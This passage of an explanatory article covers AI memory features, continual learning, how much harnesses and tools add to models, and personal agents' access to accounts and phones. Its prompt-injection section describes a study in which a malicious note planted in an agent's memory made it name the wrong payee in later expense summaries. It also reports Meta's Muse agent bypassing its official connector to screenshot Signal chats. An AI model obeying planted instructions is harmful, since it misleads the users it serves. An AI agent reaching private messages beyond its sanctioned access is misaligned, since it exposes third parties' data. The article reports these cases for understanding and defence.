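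Anthropic added recall of past chats later, in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*. That September it gave business customers a fuller memory, which Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* described as "fully optional". Individual subscribers got it in October, after tests of whether memory might reinforce harmful patterns or help users get around safeguards. Free users got it in March 2026. By August 2026, memory was on by default for individuals, but in organisations an administrator and then each user had to enable it.

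Competition helps explain how quickly companies have added memory. In March 2026 both Anthropic and Google introduced tools for importing memories from rival chatbots. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes Anthropic as trying to hold on to a surge of new customers. People have less reason to leave a chatbot that has stored a lot about them, so a company that wants its rivals' users has to help them transfer their memories.

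All three companies let users switch memory off, delete what it contains and hold temporary chats that don't add to it. Deleting one fact can take more work than users expect. In ChatGPT, a saved note remains after the user deletes the conversation it came from, and the same fact may also be in a file or a connected app. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to remove the fact from every source. The "Don't mention this again" button does not delete it from any of them.

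Claude's new topic files are easier to inspect than its old summary, but deleting a conversation no longer removes its contents from memory. The entries stay until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

### Withheld or missing?

Before models had saved notes, they mostly lacked a connection to stored facts. They could already use a fact about the user if it was in their context, and Willison called OpenAI's way of putting it there "delightfully simple". Companies added deliberate limits once the feature existed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory off, and Claude by default doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. If the user had mentioned a gluten allergy in March instead of a diet, Claude might have no record of it in June unless they had changed the default.

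People disagree about whether better storage and retrieval will be enough. If the harness always supplies the right text at the right moment, a model can behave as though it had learned from experience. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a definition that would count this as learning, since it requires only that information from earlier use goes back into the system and influences later behaviour, whether through stored text or changes to the weights.

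Patel thinks this misses most of what makes employees valuable. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they became. His human editors improved by noticing many small things about what works for his audience, and he couldn't get a model to do the same.

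In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. That December, he predicted that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical about many of these points in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

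One of Patel's own examples partly supports the other side. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. Its suggestions then improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. The model evidently could learn from his corrections while they were in its context, so losing them is a hobble in Aschenbrenner's sense. It is unclear whether notes can preserve six months of such corrections. One sentence can record someone's diet, but notes of any length may not capture an editor's sense of what makes a good clip.

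Researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere tested this more directly in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They taught a small model, Qwen3-8B, three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, finance and biology. They compared eight methods, some of which changed the model's instructions or notes and others its weights. One method that rewrote the instructions improved finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects. It changed the weights, using the model's previous version as a teacher to limit forgetting.

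Notes did better when the work stayed similar. On chains of tasks in which each action affected the next, an agent that kept a written playbook and one with retrained weights both beat the untrained model at every length tested. The researchers concluded that prompts and notes alone are not enough in most of the situations they studied, which supports Patel. However, a larger model might make better use of notes, and a commercial product could keep its finance notes in a separate file where biology notes would not displace them.

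### Changing the weights in use

If notes aren't enough, developers can let the model's weights change as people use it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers in this fast-growing area. In some, the model has a periodic "sleep" phase that moves what it has picked up in context into its weights. Unlike OpenAI's dreaming, which rewrites stored text, this changes the model itself.

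*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to add such updates to existing models. The method makes part of each layer adjustable and trains it to predict the next piece of text while the model is reading. The Berkeley group included the method in its comparison and saw no steady improvement on new tasks. But in that experiment the changes lasted for only one input, so the model could not build on them.

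Even if researchers solve the remaining technical problems, companies may decide not to let released models learn by changing their weights. Before releasing a model, a company tests its abilities, has people attack it and perhaps obtains outside approval, but the results apply only to the weights that were tested. A model that kept learning could be substantially different a few months after passing its safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification, not the computing bill, is the main drawback of letting a released model learn, and proposes a form of learning that leaves the released file unchanged. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's memory announcements do not mention changing the weights for individual users.

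### Old facts and misplaced ones

Outdated memories can make an assistant worse. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets suggestions for Singapore, even though they flew home long ago. Saved notes could also contradict each other, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. In Mishra and Mishra's customer-support tasks, adding stale records at a rate of 30% cut the success rate of the system that combined notes and search by 25 percentage points.

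Other memories are wrong from the start. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, warns that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they go only because their son plays. He adds that it may handle changes such as a divorce badly. Users can correct such mistakes only after noticing them, which is harder when an agent fills in forms than when a chatbot suggests golf clubs as a present. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical agent that submits an outdated medical record, causing its user to lose a benefit.

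Even accurate memories can cause trouble when an assistant uses them in the wrong context. New America describes a user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, while the user is applying for disability accommodations, the assistant brings up that request unprompted. The user shared the information willingly, but for a different purpose.

Sharing memory between products makes this more likely. Claude's chat and its Cowork agent have used the same memory since August 2026, and TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that users can't separate the two without turning memory off. In its announcement, Anthropic suggests having Cowork draft an update for the user's manager. If the user has also asked Claude for advice about leaving the company, the draft could mention it. Separate projects give some protection, because each has its own memory. In healthcare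 workspaces, OpenAI turns off its improved memory by default and tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using that feature.

### Instructions that outlast their source

Prompt injection is harder to clean up when an agent has memory. An instruction hidden in a document can affect an agent without memory only while the document is in its context, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a rule and follow it weeks after someone has deleted the document.

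*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 288 simulated cases, each with two sessions. In the first session, the agent encountered a malicious instruction, usually in outside material such as a note, and the researchers checked whether the instruction entered memory. They then removed the source and started a second session with an ordinary task that didn't mention what the attacker wanted. In one example, a note named the wrong company as the recipient of expense payments. When the user asked for a routine expense summary in the second session, the agent included that company's name.

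When an instruction from outside material had entered memory, the agents followed the attacker's choice in 59% to 76% of cases, across four combinations of agent and model. In about 56% of these cases on average, the agent did so while completing the user's task and showing no odd behaviour, such as going round in circles, so a user who checked only whether the summary was finished would have had no reason to suspect anything.

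These figures don't measure how often such an attack would succeed overall, because they exclude cases in which the agent never saved the instruction. The first session also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made saving a rule more natural than it would be for an agent just reading a web page. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that the success of such attacks varied substantially between memory systems.

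Users who can inspect a model's memory have some chance of catching a planted rule. Someone reading Claude's topic files might wonder why one names an unfamiliar company. ChatGPT's memory summary is less useful for this because, according to OpenAI, the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use.

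## How much more can a model do once a limit is lifted?

How much a model gains when a limit is lifted depends on the task. An agent needs memory for a task that relies on an earlier session, but for any other task memory adds overhead with no benefit.

This makes it hard to say how much lifting limits has contributed to AI progress as a whole, because it would mean comparing a few extra points on a maths test with the ability to book a table. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed a common unit for such comparisons, and Aschenbrenner drew on their results a few months later when he argued that unhobbling was a major source of progress. The unit works much better for measuring the gains from a calculator or a scratchpad than the gains from access to an inbox. More recent experiments mostly use a simpler method, keeping the model the same and changing the software around it.

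### Compute-equivalent gain

Developers can usually improve a model by training it with more computing power (compute). Giving it a calculator also improves it, at least at arithmetic. The calculator's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a maths test without a calculator and 70% with one. If reaching 70% without the calculator would take five times the training compute, the gain is 5. In general, if an enhanced model trained with compute *C* performs as well as a plain model trained with *kC*, the gain is *k*. This definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as they can.

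Forecasters often convert these factors to orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. A gain of 5 is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 5), and a gain of 20 is about 1.3. Situational Awareness puts the growth in leading models' training compute at roughly 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the gain from the calculator on that maths test would equal nearly a year and a half of growth in compute.

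### The 2023 survey

What seems to be the first systematic survey of such gains came out in December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at techniques that developers add after a model's main training. They sorted them into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser;
- prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step;
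- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's reasoning or turn it into an agent;
- solution choice, in which the model produces several answers and something picks the best;
- better data for fine-tuning.

Only the tools, and some of the scaffolding, connect a model to anything outside itself.

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Adding them typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

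The researchers searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model that used the technique beat a larger model that didn't. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of maths, factual knowledge and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times as much compute, which shows only that the gain there was more than 7-fold.

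The table gives some of their other estimates. The last column compares the cost of running the model with and without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | More than 20 on maths, facts and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT's browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
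| Looking up similar text while predicting the next word | More than 43 on one dataset, less on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

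The techniques were cheap to add, but several were expensive to use. A company may be willing to pay 200 times as much for an answer to show once that its model can solve a hard problem, but it would object to paying that much for every customer.

Davidson and his colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative as a group. The Toolformer figure is especially open to doubt, because some of the factor of 20 may reflect inefficient training of GPT-3. That model dates from 2020, before researchers had worked out how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. Aschenbrenner puts the gain from this improvement at threefold or more. The survey also took each gain from the paper that introduced the technique, and people who introduce a technique tend to test it on tasks where it works.

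### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's other main evidence came from METR, which tests what AI agents can do. By his account, the GPT-4 base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of METR's tasks. GPT-4 as released completed 20%, and by 2024 better training, tools and scaffolding had raised the figure to nearly 40%. He presents the whole rise as unhobbling.

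METR (2024) separated the effect of training from the effect of the harness. It used 195 tasks, including building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering hard science questions using the web. Its simplest agent could only run commands and Python programs. With that agent, the base model scored 5% and OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30%.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the harness, adding tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, chose the best one. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

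About three-quarters of the rise, 25 of 33 percentage points, therefore came from OpenAI's extra training, with the tools unchanged. Aschenbrenner counts that kind of training as unhobbling, so the figures support his claim by his definition. They are poor evidence that access to more tools made much difference, because even the base model had a command line but lacked the skill to do much with it.

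METR thought its estimates could be wrong in either direction. Its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which might have done better with better prompts. But they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and they left many obvious techniques untried. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score, and tools may matter less for those tasks than for office work.

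A harness can limit a model as well as help it. Two popular open-source harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model.

### Why the gains don't add up

Aschenbrenner admits that the gains from unhobbling are hard to quantify and hard to compare with those from his other two sources of progress, compute and more efficient algorithms. He forecast that those two would together contribute 3 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and left unhobbling out of that total, listing it separately as "step-changes" in usefulness. But he still judged that past gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as the growth in compute, and his evidence is too thin to support that comparison.

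The gain from a technique depends on the test. Davidson and his colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model, on human preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but they found no gain on many others. Aschenbrenner cites only the finding that people preferred a small model trained this way to one over 100 times larger. An average over all the tests would depend mainly on which tests were chosen.

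The gain also changes with the model. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and some techniques do nothing until a model is large enough to use them. So *k* depends on *C*, and a value of *k* measured on a 2022 model may be far off for a 2026 model.

Estimating the combined gain from several techniques is harder still. If step-by-step reasoning is worth a factor of 9 and a browser a factor of 13, the two together would be worth a factor of 117, or about 2.1 orders of magnitude, provided neither affected the other. But they might help with many of the same questions, in which case the second would add little. They might also reinforce each other, since a model that reasons well should make better searches. Davidson and colleagues found cases where combinations helped, but considered it unclear how much a whole collection of techniques could improve a model.

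Aschenbrenner's boldest estimate is that letting models think for longer could be worth about 3 orders of magnitude more training compute, which he compares to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He reckoned that the models of 2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of a person's thought. Millions of tokens, or several months' worth, would be about 4 orders of magnitude more. He converted this into training compute by applying the rate found in the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking could replace about 1 order of magnitude more training.

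He does say "if a similar relationship held", and it is far from certain that one would. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can tell whether a line of play is working, but someone writing a report for a month gets much less feedback.

### Where the unit breaks down

The unit has a deeper problem when applied to most of the powers that companies withheld from chatbots. Suppose researchers test whether a model can email Anya. Without a connection to an email account, the model scores 0%, even with a million times as much training. With a connection, it might score 95%. Multiplying the training compute by *k* can't make the two scores equal for any value of *k*, so the compute-equivalent gain is either infinite or undefined.

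More training can sometimes replace a tool. A larger model does more arithmetic correctly without a calculator and knows more facts without a search engine, which is why Davidson and his colleagues could estimate how much extra training would match the gains from Toolformer and WebGPT. But a model can't learn this morning's news or the contents of a private calendar from training that ended last year. The benefit of access to such information is better measured by how many tasks require it and how often the model succeeds at them once it has access.

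An infinite gain can also be trivial. For example, connecting a model to a smart light bulb gives it an infinite gain at switching on that bulb, because it couldn't do so at all before.

### The same model in different harnesses

Recent experiments avoid the problem by running the same model in different harnesses and reporting success rates and costs directly. Few published results isolate the harness's effect this way, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), because researchers tend to run either each model in its own maker's harness or every model in the same one. In the first case, a difference between two scores could come from the model, the harness or the way they work together.

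*SkillBuffBench* runs every model in each of four harnesses, with and without memory, and varies the written instructions, known as skills, that the agent can look up. Separating memory from skills matters because an agent can learn how to do a job from either one. So far the design is more valuable than the results, because it covers only four research tasks in biology and materials science.

The largest comparison uses older data. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of the same models in more than one harness. In the most extreme cases, a harness built for a particular test reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so changing the harness could cut the price as much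 as two years of progress would. Across their data, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did.

That last result depends on which harnesses were in the data. Most were specialized, each used on a single test, and some may fit their tests so closely that they would do poorly elsewhere. The general-purpose harness they were compared with could already use tools. Gundlach and his colleagues point out that the others would look far better next to one that couldn't.

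A better harness doesn't always help every model, either. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work, switching from the general harness to a specialist one made some models cheaper to run and more accurate, but made others worse. But on a test of scientific programming, a similar switch helped them all.

Two other comparisons found little effect. METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes it in about half of its attempts. METR tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and neither did hugely better than in METR's default agents. METR was not very surprised, because people usually check in while those products work, whereas its tests leave the agent alone. The research centre imec ran two smaller models on 64 coding tasks in Codex, Claude Code and a harness called Pi. Each of the six combinations solved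 between 28 and 33 tasks.

These findings can be reconciled. The harnesses that METR and imec compared all let a model read files, write code and run commands, so switching between them added few new abilities. The hundredfold difference was in cost, and imec also saw costs begin to diverge between harnesses.

But accuracy can also change a great deal. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9%, achieved in OpenAI's own harness, on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the neutral harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Both scores are accurate, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge how the model performs in the other harness.

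A safety test in one harness can miss what a model could do in another. Gundlach and his colleagues suggest measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several harnesses and taking the best result. Davidson and his colleagues propose a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures should start before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They worry that many people can afford to add a tool or an agent program to an existing model, while very few can afford to train a model.

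### Freehand and the cost of rules

A harness also contains rules about how a model may use its access. It may require the model to plan before acting, stop any command that runs too long, or summarise the conversation when the context window is nearly full. *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing most of these rules.

Freehand, a harness that Microsoft Research released on December 1, gives the model a shell, control of its own memory, and a meter showing how much context, money and time it has used. The shell is a program for running commands, and the model sets a time limit for each command. To manage its memory, the model edits the record of its work and decides what to keep. The instructions are about 200 words long and prescribe no method of working. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports that Freehand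 has roughly 350 tokens of instructions and one tool, compared with about 15,100 tokens and 23 tools for Codex and about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools for Claude Code.

The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks covering command-line work, scientific computing, professional tasks, desktop use and business automation. Freehand beat the harness made by the model's own company in all 11 combinations tested, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. In a separate side-by-side run, the other harnesses took 17% to 62% longer than Freehand. The biggest gap was on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the desktop test, where Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94 per task.

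Freehand also beat a harness that offered only a shell but still fixed the model's workflow and time limits. Cutting the number of tools can't explain that result, so at least part of Freehand's gain came from letting the model decide how to work.

In a small test reported in *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) gave two Claude models a program that took 35 seconds to build, in a harness that stopped every command after 20 seconds. The models spent eight to ten turns trying to work around the limit and succeeded in one attempt out of four. When the models could set the limit themselves, they succeeded every time, in about three turns. Alfred and Bob designed this task to exceed the time limit. On their seven ordinary tasks, the models passed everything in both harnesses, though the freer one was somewhat cheaper and faster.

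With weaker models, Freehand lost its advantage, and the companies' own harnesses won by 5 to 7 points, according to *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026). A rule that makes up for a missing skill limits a model once it has that skill. Anthropic's engineers had seen something similar on a smaller scale when a workaround for Claude Sonnet 4.5 became a useless burden for Claude Opus 4.5.

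Gundlach and his colleagues had thought it fairly unlikely that stronger models would stop needing elaborate harnesses, and speculated that a company could gain an edge by training its model inside its own harness. Freehand's results count against both ideas, at least for these benchmarks, because the companies' own harnesses did worse. However, the people who ran the comparison also built Freehand, and they tested it on work that a program can score. Some of the rules they removed may be there for customers who want an agent to behave predictably, or to ask before it deletes something. Freehand also has no sandbox by default, so users must add one.

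Freehand is also weak evidence about how much access itself helps, because Codex and Claude Code already let their models run commands and edit files. The 5.1 points measure the effect of giving models more freedom in how they use that access. The effect of having access at all could be much larger.

### The Remote Labor Index

The largest recent gains come from comparing different models at different times. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay. An agent gets credit for a project if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch got credit for 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as much.

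It would be easy to credit that rise to unhobbling, because agents gained so many powers in those 13 months. But the models changed too. Developers trained new ones, taught them to work for longer and let them think more before acting (Fable 5.2 was running at a high effort setting). To find out what access contributed, someone would also have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones. In this table the two published scores are real and the other two are invented:

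| | 2025 tools and harness | 2026 tools and harness |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 model** | 2.5% | 6% (invented) |
| **2026 model** | 20% (invented) | 41.3% |

With these numbers, the new tools would add 3.5 points to the old model's score and 21.3 points to the new model's. The share of the 38.8-point rise credited to access would therefore depend on the order of the upgrades. It would be less than a tenth if the tools were upgraded first, but more than half if the model were. About 18 of the 38.8 points would come from combining the better model with the better tools, beyond what each would add alone.

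The real missing scores may be quite different, but such an interaction is likely. The freedom Freehand gave models helped strong ones and hurt weak ones. The GPT-4 base model that METR tested could do almost nothing with a command line, while a better-trained version used it well.

Anthropic's table also puts Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%. If the two Claude models had similar tools, the 20-point gap between them comes mostly from differences in the models and in how long they were allowed to think. Running the best model of October 2025 in a current harness would show how much the tools add on their own.

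## What can personal agents reach now, and who can keep them out?

A personal agent is always on, connected to one person's accounts and able to act on that person's behalf. At the start of 2026, someone who wanted one usually had to set it up on their own machine. By late October, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered one. These agents often have the skill, the connections and their users' permission to run everyday errands, but they still face the fourth obstacle to the email to Anya, which is that another company can refuse to let them in.

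### Texting a computer at home

OpenClaw is an open-source program that keeps an agent running on the user's own computer. In *The world's biggest tech companies are betting big on computers*, CNN's Eadicicco calls it a global favourite among developers. Some developers told CNN that they ran it on a dedicated home computer for jobs like research, and texted it through WhatsApp or Telegram to check its progress while they did other things.

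OpenClaw worked with existing models, and many users ran it on Claude, which they already paid for. It added a harness that kept going without constant prompting and that people could reach from a phone, so it is a good example of unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's sense.

The clearest sign of demand was how much computing these users consumed. For a flat $20 a month, a Claude subscription had effectively let them run an agent around the clock. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that Anthropic stopped this and required users who wanted Claude in OpenClaw to pay by usage. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said its subscriptions weren't built for such usage. This shows how heavily some people used agents, but not how many did.

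Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called OpenClaw "the next ChatGPT moment", according to Republic World's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Into The 'Do-it-for-me' Era*. He had an interest in saying so, because Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on and had announced its own version of OpenClaw for businesses. But other companies also invested in the idea. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and Microsoft used OpenClaw's technology in Scout, an agent for office workers. Anthropic gave Claude subscribers something similar in March 2026, when it let them manage Claude Cowork from a phone and have Claude operate their computer while they were away, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

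In June, the market analyst Jitesh Ubrani told Eadicicco that a "whole host of issues" had to be resolved before agents like these reached the mass market. Meta launched Muse three months later. By October 21, people had downloaded it millions of times, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Most of those issues were still unresolved, but people no longer needed a spare computer or any technical knowledge to try an agent.

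### Four agents in the cloud

The big companies' agents run mainly on the companies' own computers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026), they all connect to email, calendars, payment services and other accounts, check them throughout the day, remember what they learn, and usually ask before sending a message or spending money. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* give more detail on the Meta and Google products, and ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic on its own product.

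| Agent | Accounts and apps | Where it runs | What it remembers | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Spark | Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Calendar | Google's cloud, even with the user's device off | What it learns from the user's accounts, plus recurring tasks | Certain sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something |
| Meta's Muse | Email and other services the user connects; websites, through its own browser | A separate virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud; with permission, it can also use a Mac or an Android phone | What matters to the user, including details mentioned once, until told to forget | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something |
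| OpenAI's Dots | Work apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, among others | Mainly OpenAI's cloud | What it learns from the user's accounts | Usually, sending a message or making a payment |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | More than 6,000 connectors, including Gmail and Slack; other websites, through its own browser | A virtual machine in the cloud | Everything in the user's existing Claude memory, shared across all conversations with Duet | Sending a message, paying, signing a document or deleting anything |

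The approvals in the last column are for actions. Once a user has connected an inbox, the agent can read it at any time without asking again. Companies have distinguished between reading and acting since ChatGPT's first browser, but they now give agents much more freedom. ChatGPT agent launched with Watch Mode and without memory, whereas newer agents are meant to work in the background and remember. Some connectors can also take actions. Since July 2026, Claude's connector for Microsoft 365 has been able to send email and change calendars if a company's administrators allow it.

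Anthropic has kept one firm limit on Duet. It can't trade shares or move money between accounts, even if the user approves, according to The Indian Express's *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. It can shop through two payment services, Stripe's Link and Shopify's Shop Pay, but the user must approve each purchase. In November, Anthropic began letting US subscribers link bank, loan and investment accounts to Claude to ask questions about their own money.

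Software also checks what these agents do. Meta runs a second agent, called Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse but separated from it. Nothing Muse does can reach the internet unless Sentinel approves, and Sentinel decides when to ask the user. Duet has a classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, which is designed to block credit card and government ID numbers. Duet shares details of the user's health or finances only if the user has explicitly told it to, according to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. So software often decides when a person gets a say, and Shivam notes that choosing which actions should need approval remains difficult.

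Both companies also keep passwords away from the model. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, even one the user types into its browser. When Muse pays through Link, the shop gets a card number that works only once. These measures limit what a tricked model could give away, but they do much less to stop it misusing an account it is already signed in to.

The four products are at different stages. Muse is free for most purposes, but at launch only adults in the United States could use it, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. OpenAI at first limited Dots to customers paying at least $100 a month, then opened them to $20 subscribers on December 2, Fortune reported. Duet is a preview with a waiting list. Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge what is urgent and is weaker at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Duet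 checks accounts only every few hours, because checking constantly would use up a subscriber's allowance.

### A record that nobody had before

Employers have traditionally kept work and private life apart by issuing a separate phone or laptop, but this does little against an agent that signs in to accounts. If an employee connects both a work calendar and a personal one, the agent's memory will contain both, whichever device the employee uses. The employer may be able to prevent this by blocking the connection to work systems, but it has few other options once the data is in the employee's private account with an AI company.

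Arnold & Porter's lawyers give the example of an employee whose agent orders her lunch. One day it orders for a client too, then drafts the expense claim. The agent's history then contains a business record alongside everything else it did for her that week, and the other side in a lawsuit could ask for it. A morning briefing that ranks a client's deadline next to a child's doctor's appointment might even be evidence of what she was paying attention to.

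In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that legal privilege did not protect 31 documents a defendant had made with a consumer AI tool, partly because of the tool's privacy terms. The defendant had also put his lawyers' advice into the tool, and the judge held that he gave up the privilege over that advice by doing so. Nobody has yet tested whether the same happens when an agent reads a lawyer's email while sorting an inbox. A court might treat that case differently because the user would have made no decision about the email.

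### Three ways into a phone

Suppose Anya answers the invitation to coffee through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the user wants an agent to deal with her reply. An agent can reach what is on a phone in three main ways, and a different party can block each one.

The tidiest way to give a phone's assistant access to an app is for the app's developer to publish a list of actions the assistant can request, much as a model requests a tool. Apple's system for this is called App Intents and Google's is called AppFunctions. The developer chooses which actions to offer, so a messaging app could let an assistant send messages but not read old ones. If the developer publishes no actions, the assistant can't reach the app by this route.

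An agent can instead read the screen and imitate taps, as in computer use on a desktop. This requires the operating system's permission but not the app developer's cooperation. Phones and computers already have such permissions for screen readers and other software that helps people with disabilities. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Muse had used these permissions on a Mac to open Signal, take screenshots of chats, extract the text and reproduce it in its own app. A later Reuters report, carried by The Korea Times as *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026), says that Muse had bypassed Meta's own Connector, the official tool for giving it access, and relied on broad permissions that the user had granted during setup. On an Android phone, Muse got Signal messages from notifications.

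Meta responded that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions the user explicitly grants, much the same answer it gave in the dispute over Full Disk Access. Here too, users may not have realised what those permissions covered.

The last way in is for a cloud agent to sign in to the same email or shopping account that the phone uses, leaving the phone only for giving instructions and approvals. Apple and Google can't easily stop this, but the company that runs the account can. This method also doesn't work for services such as Signal, which has no website where an agent could sign in and read messages, so the agent has to get Anya's reply from a device.

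Apple and Google give their own assistants the most access. Apple's redesigned Siri can recognise what is on the screen and act across apps, and Google's Gemini Intelligence also reads the screen to help with requests. Other companies' agents depend on permissions the user grants. Apple's November update to the Mac blocked the method Muse had used to reach Signal, but it also added agent permissions that offer similar powers.

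People can turn off parts of the built-in assistants. A guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains how to disable Apple Intelligence in the iPhone's settings, but says Siri has no equally complete off switch.

Assistants built into the operating system have arrived more slowly in the EU than in many other places, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relays a report by Politico. Muse has since launched in the UK. Some of the delay may be ordinary caution with new products, since Muse and Duet were both available only in the United States at first. A month before the report, digital regulators had also warned that AI products could increase the risks to consumers and make those risks spread faster.

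### Signal's incomplete remedy

On November 20, 2026, Signal said it would block screenshots on phones by default to keep AI agents out of private chats. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, called the spread of agents into operating systems "an existential threat to Signal".

Signal encrypts each message so that only the people in the conversation can read it, not Signal itself. But a phone has to decrypt a message to display it. An assistant that reads the screen gets the plain text and may send it to a server for processing, so another company may end up with the message even though the encryption has not failed.

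On iPhones running iOS 27, Signal has a new setting called "Block Siri AI", which is on by default. On Android, it uses an older setting, "Screen security", against screen capture by assistants. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* explains that when Signal detects a screenshot on an iPhone, or an assistant reading the screen on Android, the app offers to turn the protection off. Users can therefore still choose to let an assistant in.

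Whittaker wrote that the "remedy is incomplete", and the gaps are large. Smalley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* that an agent might still retrieve messages from files on the device. Third-party agents can read notifications. On the Mac, where Muse had taken its screenshots, Signal found no reliable way to block them. The setting also covers only one end of a conversation. Anya can keep Siri out of her own phone, but if the person she is messaging has switched the protection off, an assistant on their phone can read everything she writes to them.

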